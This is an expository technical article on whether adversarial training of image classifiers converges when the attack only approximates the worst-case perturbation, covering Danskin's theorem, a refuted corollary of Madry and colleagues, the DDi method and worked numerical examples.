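# Convergence of adversarial training when the attack only approximates the worst case

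## What does adversarial training minimise, and what would count as convergence?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network that classifies images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training does not give this protection. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of Google's image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record. At each step of adversarial training, an attack searches for a perturbation of the input that raises the network's loss, and a gradient step then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still rank adversarial training as the most effective empirical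 defence.

The usual mathematical justification of adversarial training assumes that the attack finds the worst perturbation, which it seldom does on a deep network. Whether training still converges depends on what it minimises and on what we mean by convergence.

### The robust loss

Write θ for the weights of the network. For a training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, let L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) be the loss after someone adds the perturbation δᵢ to the image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker may choose any δᵢ from a perturbation set, usually all perturbations whose norm is at most a budget ε. Under the common ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may move by up to ε in either direction. The robust loss is the largest loss the attacker can cause, averaged over the n training examples:

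φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Adversarial training aims to minimise φ over θ. Each image has its own perturbation, so we can stack the perturbations into a single vector δ, write f(θ, δ) for the average loss, and shorten the definition to φ(θ) = max over δ of f(θ, δ). The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights θ.

A maximiser δ* is a perturbation that attains the maximum loss φ(θ). The attack returns an approximation δ̂, and f(θ, δ̂) ≤ φ(θ) because φ(θ) is the maximum over all allowed perturbations. The difference ν = φ(θ) − f(θ, δ̂) is the value gap. It isn't visible during training, because the loss curve plots f(θ, δ̂), which is only a lower bound on the robust loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation.

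In logistic regression the gap can be zero, because a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. The model computes a score w·x + b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers y(w·x + b), reducing it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss on one example is therefore log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ordinary logistic model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks have no such formula, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, called the exact inner maximisation intractable in general.

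### Two attacks, and one step by hand

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack. It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

δ̂ = ε · sign(∇_δ f(θ, 0))

The projected gradient attack (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and projects the result back into the perturbation set:

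δᵏ⁺¹ = Π(δᵏ + α · sign(∇_δ f(θ, δᵏ)))

For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection Π clips each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε. Practitioners usually start the attack from a random point in the set. The "D" in PGD stands for descent, although the attack ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending on the negative loss.

Take an image of two pixels whose loss is f(δ) = 1 + 2δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 10δ₁δ₂, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. Suppose PGD has reached δ = (0.08, −0.02), where the loss is 1.168. The gradient is (2 − 10δ₂, 0.4 − 10δ₁) = (2.2, −0.4), so the signs are (+1, −1) and the step leads to (0.12, −0.06). The first coordinate exceeds ε, so clipping returns the point to (0.10, −0.06), where the loss is 1.236. One more step reaches the true maximum, 1.26, at the corner (0.10, −0.10). The gradient at the origin is (2, 0.4), so FGSM moves to (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is 1.14, a value gap of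 0.12. FGSM moves the second pixel in the wrong direction because the slope in δ₂ becomes negative once δ₁ exceeds 0.04.

### The training loop

With an attack in hand, one round of adversarial training has four lines:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Run the attack on each example with the current weights θₜ, and keep its answer δ̂.
3. Treat δ̂ as a constant and compute gₜ, the batch average of the gradient of the loss in θ at δ̂.
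4. Update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ, where η is the learning rate.

The main theoretical difficulty arises in line 3. The perturbation δ̂ returned by the attack depends on the weights θ, so by the chain rule the derivative of f(θ, δ̂(θ)) has two terms. One is the gradient in θ with δ̂ held fixed, and the other accounts for how δ̂ changes with θ. The training loop uses only the first. In the code of *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, the attack function returns a "detached" perturbation, which the software treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The standard justification for omitting the second term is Danskin's theorem, which requires an exact maximiser.

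For attacks built on signs, the dropped term is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the weights. They also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the weights, and found a weaker benefit. From a fixed starting point, the perturbation returned by FGSM or sign-based PGD stays constant under small changes in the weights, then jumps when a sign flips. Between jumps, training follows the exact gradient of the attack's loss, f(θ, δ̂(θ)). This function lies on or below φ, can be discontinuous, and need not have the same minima as φ.

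The min-max view developed over a few years. Goodfellow and colleagues described their training as minimising a worst-case error, though their objective gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. In 2015 Huang, Xu and colleagues wrote down the min-max objective in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* and proposed taking the gradient at the maximiser. Shaham and colleagues derived the same objective that year from robust optimisation, which optimises for worst-case data, and alternated one ascent step with one descent step. In 2017 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues presented the version that later work builds on, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They replaced the one-step attack with PGD and tested the trained networks against attacks other than the one used in training.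 Under the strongest attacks they tried within the standard budgets, their networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

### Slopes of a function with kinks

φ may not be differentiable everywhere, because a maximum of several functions can have a kink where one overtakes another. For example, the robust loss of logistic regression contains ‖w‖₁, and each |wⱼ| has a corner at zero. The lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) uses a smaller example with one weight, where f(θ, δ) = θδ and δ is between −1 and 1. The attacker picks δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when it is negative, so φ(θ) = |θ|, which has a kink at zero.

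The directional derivative of φ at θ in the direction h is the slope one meets on setting out that way:

φ′(θ; h) = lim, as t falls to 0, of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t

A descent direction is a direction along which φ falls for every sufficiently small step, and a negative directional derivative guarantees this. At θ = 2, the directional derivative of |θ| is −1 to the left and +1 to the right, so left is a descent direction. At θ = 0, it is +1 in both directions, so there is no descent direction.

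The subdifferential replaces the single gradient with a set. For a convex function, one whose graph never rises above its chords, this set contains the slope of every line that touches the graph at the point and stays on or below it elsewhere. For |θ| at 0, these slopes fill the interval [−1, 1]. Clarke's version, which also works for nonconvex functions, collects the limits of gradients at nearby points and fills in everything between them. For |θ| at 0, the limits are −1 and +1, which again gives [−1, 1]. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero or, at a kink, where the subdifferential contains zero. By this definition, 0 is stationary for |θ|, but also for −|θ|, where it is a maximum. A proof of convergence to a Clarke stationary point therefore does not show that the point is even a local minimum.

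The proofs use three more terms. A function is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. It is strongly concave if it curves downward at least as much as a fixed quadratic, which makes the maximiser unique. It is weakly convex if adding a fixed quadratic makes it convex. For example, |θ| is weakly convex, but −|θ| is not.

### Four things that people call convergence

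For fixed weights, an attack has settled when further steps no longer raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues saw this happen within a small number of PGD steps, from random starts, on both of their datasets. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave a numerical test for this, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), and separately analysed the convergence of the whole min-max problem. They were right to separate the two, because an attack settles for only one setting of the weights and may stop below the true maximum.

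The height of the plateau also does not rank models reliably. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss curves for two adversarially trained models ended only 0.052 apart after 20 PGD steps, yet the models' accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points. These losses and accuracies cannot come from the same attack on the same images. One model had an accuracy of 8.35%, and every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so its mean loss under that attack must have exceeded 0.63. But one curve ended at 0.388 and the other within 0.052 of it. The curves most likely record a weaker attack, which had levelled off on both models without revealing the difference in their robustness.

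The weights can also settle, meaning that θₜ₊₁ − θₜ tends to zero. A learning rate that decays fast enough causes this whatever the gradient is, and a bad attack can cause it too. In the example f(θ, δ) = θδ, the gradient in θ is δ̂, so an attack that always returned δ̂ = 0 would leave the weight at θ = 3, with a robust loss of 3, even though decreasing θ would reduce that loss. Conversely, with an exact attack, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a starting point of θ = 0.05, the weight alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 and never settles, although the robust loss is always within 0.05 of its minimum.

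Reaching a stationary point of φ is a stricter demand, and most of the optimisation theory aims to prove this because finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in general. The size of the gradient doesn't reliably show how close the weights are to a minimum at a kink. The hopping weight's gradient, for example, has size 1 at every step, however small the learning rate. Theorists therefore often use the gradient of a smoothed substitute, the Moreau envelope. In a few models, though not in neural networks, a stationary point is guaranteed to be the global minimum. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows that the robust loss of least squares under ℓ2 attacks is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as a fixed quadratic, and so has a single minimiser.

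A user wants φ to be small. With cross-entropy, a misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, so the share of training images misclassified under some allowed perturbation is at most φ(θ)/ln 2. Substituting the attack's loss for φ bounds only the share misclassified under that particular attack, and the share under the worst allowed perturbations can be far larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it scored 95.1% against FGSM on the evaluation set and 0.0% against seven steps of PGD.

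Even a perfect optimiser cannot reduce φ below the minimum that the architecture permits. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Lee and Chung found a milder form of this limit when they trained 60 models of each architecture with several adversarial methods. At their best epochs, all 60 models of the mid-sized ResNet-18 got the same 5,217 training images wrong, compared with 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. These counts are consistent with a minimum φ that falls as networks grow, but they do not prove that there is one.

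None of the four outcomes guarantees robustness on new images, because φ averages over the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) continued PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 well past the usual stopping point. The robust training loss kept falling, but the error on attacked test images reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbed to 51.4% by the end. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, this error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at ε = 4/255. A theorem about optimising φ could therefore hold in full for a run whose robustness on new images is getting worse. The effect is milder for small budgets, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). It is partly due to a shortage of data. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, present a theorem by Schmidt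 and colleagues about a data distribution for which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while learning a robust one that merely beats chance takes far more.

### Where practice departs from the ideal

The simplest convergence argument would assume an exact attack with a unique maximiser, a smooth loss and a gradient computed on all the data. Real training violates all of these assumptions, and some violations matter more than others.

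The most familiar source of gradient error is minibatch noise, since the gradient from a random batch matches the full gradient only on average. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) found that gradients are larger and more variable in adversarial training than in ordinary training. This slows progress, but sampling errors tend to cancel over many batches, whereas an attack that misses the same kind of perturbation every time biases every update the same way.

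Attacks also stop early, since each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps. The resulting network had 50.0% accuracy against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, so the seven-step attack missed a damaging perturbation for at least 4.2% of the test images. Even with more steps, PGD can miss the worst case by stopping at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss but a distant perturbation would. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist.

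The ReLU, the most common unit in these networks, also complicates proofs that rely on smoothness. It outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. The gradient can still be computed on either side of the jump, and Mądry and colleagues argued, fairly for this purpose, that training will never land exactly on it. But the proofs also need the gradient to change little over short distances, and it can jump between two points on opposite sides of zero however close they are.

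φ has kinks wherever two different perturbations tie for the worst loss, even if the network has no ReLUs. In the example of |θ|, δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie at θ = 0, which produces a kink even though θδ is smooth. An exact attack would return only one of the tied perturbations, and a weight update that lowers the loss at that perturbation can raise it at the other.

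## Is the gradient at a worst-case input a direction in which the robust loss falls?

A small step against the gradient at a worst-case input does not always lower the robust loss φ, even when the attack is exact. If only one perturbation attains the worst loss, the gradient of the loss at that perturbation is also the gradient of φ, and a small step against it lowers φ. If several perturbations tie, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise φ. Mądry and colleagues claimed in an appendix that any worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction, and later papers repeated the claim before a group at EPFL in Lausanne refuted it in 2023.

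We assume for now that the attack always returns a true maximiser δ*, to isolate the effect of ties. Attacks that stop at a perturbation with lower loss cause further problems, discussed later.

### Danskin's theorem

In 1966 the mathematician John Danskin published a formula for the slope of a maximum. It has three hypotheses. The perturbation set must be nonempty and compact, which in ordinary space means closed and bounded, as the set ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is. The loss f(θ, δ) must be continuous. Finally, f must have a gradient in θ for every δ, and this gradient must vary continuously with θ and δ together. Under these hypotheses, φ has a directional derivative in every direction h:

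φ′(θ; h) = max { h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ }

The formula takes the slope of the loss along h with each maximiser held fixed, and selects the largest of these slopes. It does not require the loss to be concave in δ, convex in θ, or differentiable in δ. The irregular loss surface that an attack faces on a deep network therefore does not invalidate the formula, though it makes a maximiser very hard to find.

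The proof traps the slope of φ between two bounds. For the lower bound, pick any maximiser δ* at θ and keep it while the weights move to θ + th. The robust loss there is at least f(θ + th, δ*), and at θ it equals f(θ, δ*), so

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [f(θ + th, δ*) − f(θ, δ*)] / t

As t shrinks to zero, the right-hand side tends to h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ*). This holds for every maximiser δ*, so the slope of φ in the direction h is at least the largest of these values.

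For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximiser at the new weights θ + th. Now φ(θ + th) equals f(θ + th, δₜ), while φ(θ) is at least f(θ, δₜ), so the inequality reverses:

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≤ [f(θ + th, δₜ) − f(θ, δₜ)] / t

By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side equals h · ∇_θ f at δₜ and at some weights between θ and θ + th. Because the perturbation set is compact, the perturbations δₜ cluster around some limit as t shrinks, and because f is continuous, this limit is a maximiser at θ. The gradient is continuous too, so the right-hand side cannot end up above the maximum in Danskin's formula. The two bounds meet. (Mądry and colleagues' version of the theorem omits the continuity of f in δ. The proof needs it, since without it the maximum might not exist.)

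With a unique maximiser, the formula has a single term, and φ′(θ; h) = h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ*) for every h. The slope is then linear in h, and since φ changes by at most a constant times the distance moved near each point, φ is differentiable at θ:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ*)

This equation justifies treating the perturbation as a constant in the training loop. The worst perturbation may shift as the weights change, but the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum. A step against the gradient lowers φ at the rate ‖∇_θ f(θ, δ*)‖² per unit of learning rate.

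### The error in Corollary A.2

With a deep network, the maximiser is not guaranteed to be unique. Mądry and colleagues drop the uniqueness condition in Corollary A.2, where they assert that if δ̄ is any maximiser and the gradient ∇_θ f(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −∇_θ f(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ.

Their proof applies Danskin's formula in the direction h = ∇_θ f(θ, δ̄). The formula takes the maximum of h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ) over all maximisers δ, including δ̄, so φ′(θ; h) is at least h · h = ‖h‖², which is positive. From this they conclude that the gradient gives a descent direction.

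The inequality is correct, but it shows only that φ rises when the weights move along +h. Training moves them along −h. For a differentiable function this makes no difference, because the slopes in two opposite directions are negatives of each other, but at a kink both can be positive. Danskin's formula in the direction that training takes is

φ′(θ; −h) = − min { h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ) : δ is a maximiser at θ }

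For this slope to be negative, h · ∇_θ f(θ, δ) has to be positive at every maximiser. The proof checks it at one.

The argument works when the input and the weights are both chosen to lower the same loss. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attackers who can tamper with a model as well as its inputs, has a proposition of this kind. With a minimum in place of the maximum, Danskin's formula takes the smallest slope over the tied inputs. Along the negative gradient at one of them, that input's slope is −‖h‖², so the smallest slope is at most −‖h‖². Ties therefore don't invalidate the argument in a min-min problem. The sign error in Corollary A.2 amounts to treating a min-max problem as a min-min problem.

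Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. In a lecture, co-author Cevher uses the earlier example, f(θ, δ) = θδ with φ(θ) = |θ|, as the counterexample. At θ = 0, all allowed δ tie as the worst case. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient in θ is then 1, so a gradient descent step of size η moves θ to −η, and the robust loss rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

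By then other papers had repeated the claim. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes an attack based on Taylor expansions, states it almost unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the two gradients are equal, without the condition on ties, though it warns that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack. Even after the refutation, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the shorthand, introducing PGD training as based on Danskin's theorem, with an attack believed to come close enough to the optimum. That description is vaguer than Corollary A.2, and so not false in the same way, but it omits the condition on ties.

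### A descent that the gradient misses

The tie in the |θ| example is arguably harmless, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. With two weights, a tie can occur at a point where a descent direction exists but the negative gradient at a worst-case input is not one.

Take a linear model with loss f(θ, δ) = −θ · (x + δ), an input x = (1.5, 0), and an attacker who may move each coordinate by up to 1. The worst perturbation pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which gives

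φ(θ) = −1.5θ₁ + |θ₁| + |θ₂|

At θ = (1, 0) the robust loss is −0.5. The loss is the negative of a score and can fall without limit, so only its changes matter here. The attacker must choose δ₁ = −1, but δ₂ can be anything from −1 to 1 because the second weight is zero. All of these perturbations are exact maximisers, but the gradient in θ, −(x + δ) = (−0.5, −δ₂), varies with the choice of δ₂.

| Maximiser | Gradient in θ | Rate of change of φ when stepping against it |
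|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 1) | +0.75 |
| (−1, −0.25) | (−0.5, 0.25) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −0.25 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.5, −1) | +0.75 |

At the maximiser (−1, −1), training moves the weights in the direction (0.5, −1). Increasing θ₁ lowers φ at rate 0.25, but moving θ₂ away from zero in either direction raises φ at rate 1, so φ rises at a net rate of 0.75. The attack pushed the second coordinate down, so training makes the second weight negative, which an attacker can exploit by pushing the coordinate up. At the equally good maximiser (−1, 0), training does not change θ₂, and φ falls at rate 0.25.

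More generally, φ changes at rate |δ₂| − 0.25, so the step decreases φ only if δ₂ is between −0.25 and 0.25. A sign-based PGD attack leaves δ₂ at its random starting value, because the loss does not depend on δ₂ and the gradient in that coordinate is zero. With a uniform random start, one run in four gives a descent direction. FGSM, although usually the weaker attack, starts from the unperturbed input and returns (−1, 0), which is the best maximiser for training here.

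### Danskin's Descent Direction

Danskin's formula also suggests a remedy, which is to use more than one maximiser. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi):

1. Run the attack several times on the current weights and keep the m perturbations δ¹, …, δᵐ that it finds.
2. Compute the gradient in θ at each one, gᵢ = ∇_θ f(θ, δⁱ).
3. Find the nonnegative coefficients α₁, …, αₘ, summing to 1, that make the combination g = α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ as short as possible.
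4. Move the weights along −g.

A minimax argument shows why the shortest combination gives the steepest descent. Suppose that the m perturbations are all the maximisers there are. By Danskin's theorem, the steepest descent direction of unit length is the h that minimises the largest of the slopes h · gᵢ. The largest slope equals the largest weighted average of the slopes, so we minimise h · (α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ) over h and maximise it over α. This expression is linear in h and linear in α, so by a minimax theorem the minimum and maximum can be swapped. For fixed α, the best h points directly against the combination and achieves a slope of minus its length. Maximising over α therefore selects the shortest combination. If that combination is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order and θ is a stationary point, as happens for |θ| at 0 with the gradients 1 and −1.

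In the two-weight example, suppose the attack has found (−1, −1) and (−1, 0.5), with gradients (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5). A step against either gradient alone raises φ. Adding 1/3 of the first gradient to 2/3 of the second cancels the second components and gives (−0.5, 0). The direction of steepest descent is the negative of this sum, (0.5, 0).

DDi's guarantee depends on having enough maximisers. If δ₂ were above 0.25 for both perturbations, no weighted average would cancel the second components, and DDi would also increase the robust loss. With m perturbations from uniform random starts, the chance that DDi fails to find a descent direction is 2 × 0.375ᵐ, which is 75% for one perturbation, 28% for two and about 1 in 9,000 for ten. But if the model had a hundred zero weights instead of one, ten perturbations would almost never suffice, because ten random gradients cannot cancel in a hundred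 directions. In the doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Latorre Gomez (2023) calls DDi the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. That description is fair when DDi uses the full set of maximisers. The theorem guarantees much less for the handful that an attack can supply at each update of a large network, and each additional perturbation requires another attack and another gradient.

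Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on a small synthetic problem for 50 iterations and on CIFAR-10, where Cevher's plots show a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. On the synthetic problem, DDi found better directions than PGD. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose more steeply with DDi early in training, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues claim the early gain only for networks with smooth activations and no BatchNorm, a layer that rescales each unit's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch.

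They also concede that PGD training still does better on networks with ReLUs and BatchNorm, and that current theory cannot explain why. This is a large concession, because most adversarially trained image classifiers have both. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher described an experiment that adds BatchNorm, ReLUs and momentum back one after another, since the theory covers none of them. ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous. With BatchNorm, the loss on one image depends on the perturbations of all the others in the batch, so the attacker's problem no longer splits into one problem per image. Momentum moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, so even a perfect descent direction determines only part of the step.

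Later experiments on text give another reason for caution. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained classifiers on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews with several methods, including DDi, and attacked them with four programs that alter the text. Against one of these, DeepWordBug, an ordinarily trained classifier kept 20.1% accuracy and the DDi classifier 66.7%. But the DDi classifier was so overconfident that its probabilities barely changed when the text did, and the attacks rely on those probabilities to choose what to alter. When DeepWordBug searched on a copy of the DDi classifier with its confidence scaled back to normal, the original classifier's accuracy on the resulting texts fell to 22.9%. Across the four attacks, DDi's remaining advantage over ordinary training was between 0.4 and 2.8 percentage points, mostly within the spread between runs.

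Ordinary training with normalised gradients and no adversarial examples gave a similar false appearance of robustness, with 59.1% accuracy against DeepWordBug before the correction and 21.1% after it. Step length may therefore account for much of what looked like a benefit of better directions. These results do not overturn the ones on CIFAR-10, because attacking text is a different problem from making small changes to pixels, but they are a reason to recheck the early lead there with an attack that corrects for overconfidence.

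### Uphill steps on the way down

Defenders of the usual practice rightly reply that an algorithm can converge without descending at every step. The two-weight example shows how. If training starts at θ = (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 and the attack returns the bad maximiser (−1, −1), the weights move to (1.05, −0.1) and φ rises from −0.5 to −0.425. The second weight is now negative, so the maximiser is unique, (−1, 1), with gradient (−0.5, −1). The next step leads to (1.10, 0), where φ = −0.55. Two steps along the direction of steepest descent would have reached the same point.

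The general argument concerns subgradient methods, which step against any one element of the subdifferential. When f is convex in θ, a version of Danskin's theorem identifies the subdifferential of φ as the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this version in its analysis of a Gaussian model, after a change of variables. The gradient g at any single maximiser is then a valid subgradient, so a plane through φ(θ) with slope g never rises above φ. If θ° minimises φ, this gives

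g · (θ − θ°) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ°)

The right-hand side is positive unless θ is already optimal, so a step against g brings the weights closer to θ° whenever its size η is less than 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ°)) / ‖g‖². The same step can increase the robust loss. Corollary A.2 was meant to show that the loss falls, but for convex problems only the distance to the minimiser is guaranteed to fall.

This repairs the justification for convex losses, such as that of logistic regression. The loss of a deep network is not convex in the weights, so the inequality above no longer holds. Under Danskin's hypotheses, however, the gradient at any exact maximiser still belongs to Clarke's subdifferential of φ. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general theorem for losses with kinks in θ, such as those of ReLU networks, and stresses that obtaining even one element of the subdifferential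 requires at least one optimal perturbation. Convergence of subgradient steps on a nonconvex φ needs a separate proof with its own conditions.

In a lecture, Cevher marks Corollary A.2 as "proven wrong" and remarks on the next slide that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. These can both be true because the corollary was meant to guarantee descent at each step, which convergence does not require.

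### How often perturbations tie

Exact ties between maximisers cause problems only where φ is not differentiable. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends a theorem of Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal to prove that if φ and f(·, δ*) both have gradients at θ, those gradients are equal, however many other maximisers there are. With δ* held fixed, the difference φ − f(·, δ*) is never negative and is zero at θ, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero.

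Near each point, φ changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. By Rademacher's theorem, the kinks of such a function, where it is not differentiable, form a set of volume zero. So if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the gradient at any exact maximiser is the gradient of φ with probability one. Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning to justify ignoring the kinks of the ReLU, and it would have been a better argument here than Corollary A.2.

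Training does not choose weights at random, and lowering φ often moves them towards a kink, as it does with |θ|. In the two-weight example, the term |θ₂| pulls the second weight to the value at which perturbations tie. Something similar seems to have happened in the robust MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, followed by a threshold. Changes to a pixel well below the threshold do not affect the output, so all of them tie. But where such a pixel lies next to a bright one, it multiplies one of the zero weights, and perturbing it changes the gradient with respect to that weight. If those weights are exactly zero, the situation is the same as in the two-weight example.

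Gradient steps seldom leave a weight at exactly zero, so near-ties are the more realistic worry. When θ₂ is slightly above zero, the maximiser (−1, −1) is unique and a small enough step along the negative gradient always lowers φ, which is not guaranteed at an exact tie. A step of size η overshoots the kink and raises φ whenever θ₂ is less than 0.375η. At a learning rate of 0.1, this affects a strip of width 0.0375 on each side of the kink, and at 0.01 the strip is ten times narrower.

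Deep networks have many near-ties for the worst perturbation. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found local maxima with similar losses that were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, at angles close to 90°. Cevher's talk shows the same pattern and describes optimised perturbations as typically not unique. Similar losses do not establish an exact tie, because one perturbation may still have a slightly higher loss. A near-tie makes a step increase the robust loss φ only if the weight gradients at the two perturbations conflict. If g is the gradient at the worst perturbation and g′ the gradient at a close rival, a step of size η changes the rival's loss by about −η g · g′. To first order, the rival can therefore raise φ above its old value only if g · g′ is negative and η|g · g′| exceeds the difference between their losses. How often that happens cannot be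 inferred from the distances between perturbations.

Averaging over images also reduces the effect. A tie on one image out of n changes the full gradient by an amount proportional to 1/n, which can reverse the slope of φ only if the full gradient is itself small. Ties at a zero weight can affect every image at once, but random starts help the resulting errors cancel. In a batch of 100 copies of the input from the two-weight example, each with its own random start, the values of δ₂ largely cancel in the average gradient. The step then fails to lower φ less than once in 10,000 batches, compared with three times in four for a single input. Averaging over the batch thus has much the same effect as DDi, with no extra computation. However, the errors accumulate over weights, and with ten zero weights instead of one, the same batch would usually give a step that raises φ.

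These calculations suggest that ties matter most late in training, when the average gradient is small and the weights have settled near kinks. DDi's reported advantage on CIFAR-10 appeared early in training, which is a reason to doubt that avoiding ties produced it.

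## What happens when the attack stops at a local maximum?

When the attack stops at a local maximum, training can raise the robust loss φ at every step while the training loss falls. This can happen even when the value gap ν is tiny, because the weight update depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbation δ̂ the attack returns, and a small ν does not limit the error in that gradient.

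Write ĝ for the gradient that training uses, ∇_θ f(θ, δ̂), and g* for the gradient at the exact maximiser δ*. If δ* is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the slope of φ along the training step:

φ′(θ; −ĝ) = −g* · ĝ

A small step therefore lowers φ if the angle between the two gradients is less than 90° and raises φ if it is more. The value gap does not appear in the formula.

### Two maxima with almost equal losses

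Take one weight θ and one pixel, with a perturbation δ between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 + 2θ at δ = 1 and 0.99 − θ at δ = −1, with a valley in between:

f(θ, δ) = ½(1 + δ)(1 + 2θ) + ½(1 − δ)(0.99 − θ) − (1 + θ²)(1 − δ²)

The last term creates the valley and is zero at both ends. For every θ, the two ends are the only local maxima, so φ(θ) is the larger of 1 + 2θ and 0.99 − θ. The graph of φ is V-shaped, with its lowest point at θ = −1/300, where φ is about 0.993.

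At θ = 0, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, with loss 1 and gradient 2. An attack that ends at δ = −1 finds a loss of 0.99, only 0.01 below the worst case, but the gradient there is −1, which has the wrong sign. A step with learning rate η therefore moves the weight to η and raises the worst-case loss φ from 1 to 1 + 2η.

Suppose the attack always returns δ = −1. With η = 0.1, ten steps bring the weight to θ = 1. The reported loss has then fallen from 0.99 to −0.01, while φ has risen from 1 to 3. The loss can be negative here, as in the earlier linear example. Both trends continue without limit, but the training curve shows only the falling loss.

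Suppose instead that the value gap never exceeds 0.01. At δ = −1 the gap is 0.01 + 3θ, so when θ is positive the attack has to return δ = 1, and the next step lowers θ by 2η. Below θ = −1/150 it has to return δ = −1, which raises θ by η. In between, it may return either. The weight therefore stays between −1/150 − 2η and η, and φ stays within 1/150 + 2η of its minimum. The gap has to stay small as the weights move, since both attacks may fall short of the maximum by the same 0.01 at the first step.

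With small steps, PGD with one random start ends at the maximum on the side of the valley floor where it started, and at θ = 0 it reaches the wrong one almost half the time. Each training step at δ = 1 lowers the weight by 2η and each step at δ = −1 raises it by η, so the weight drifts down until the attack returns δ = −1 two times in three. With a small learning rate, this happens near θ = −0.62, where φ is about 1.61. The average reported loss there is 0.993, the same as the minimum of φ, so training would look successful on the loss curve.

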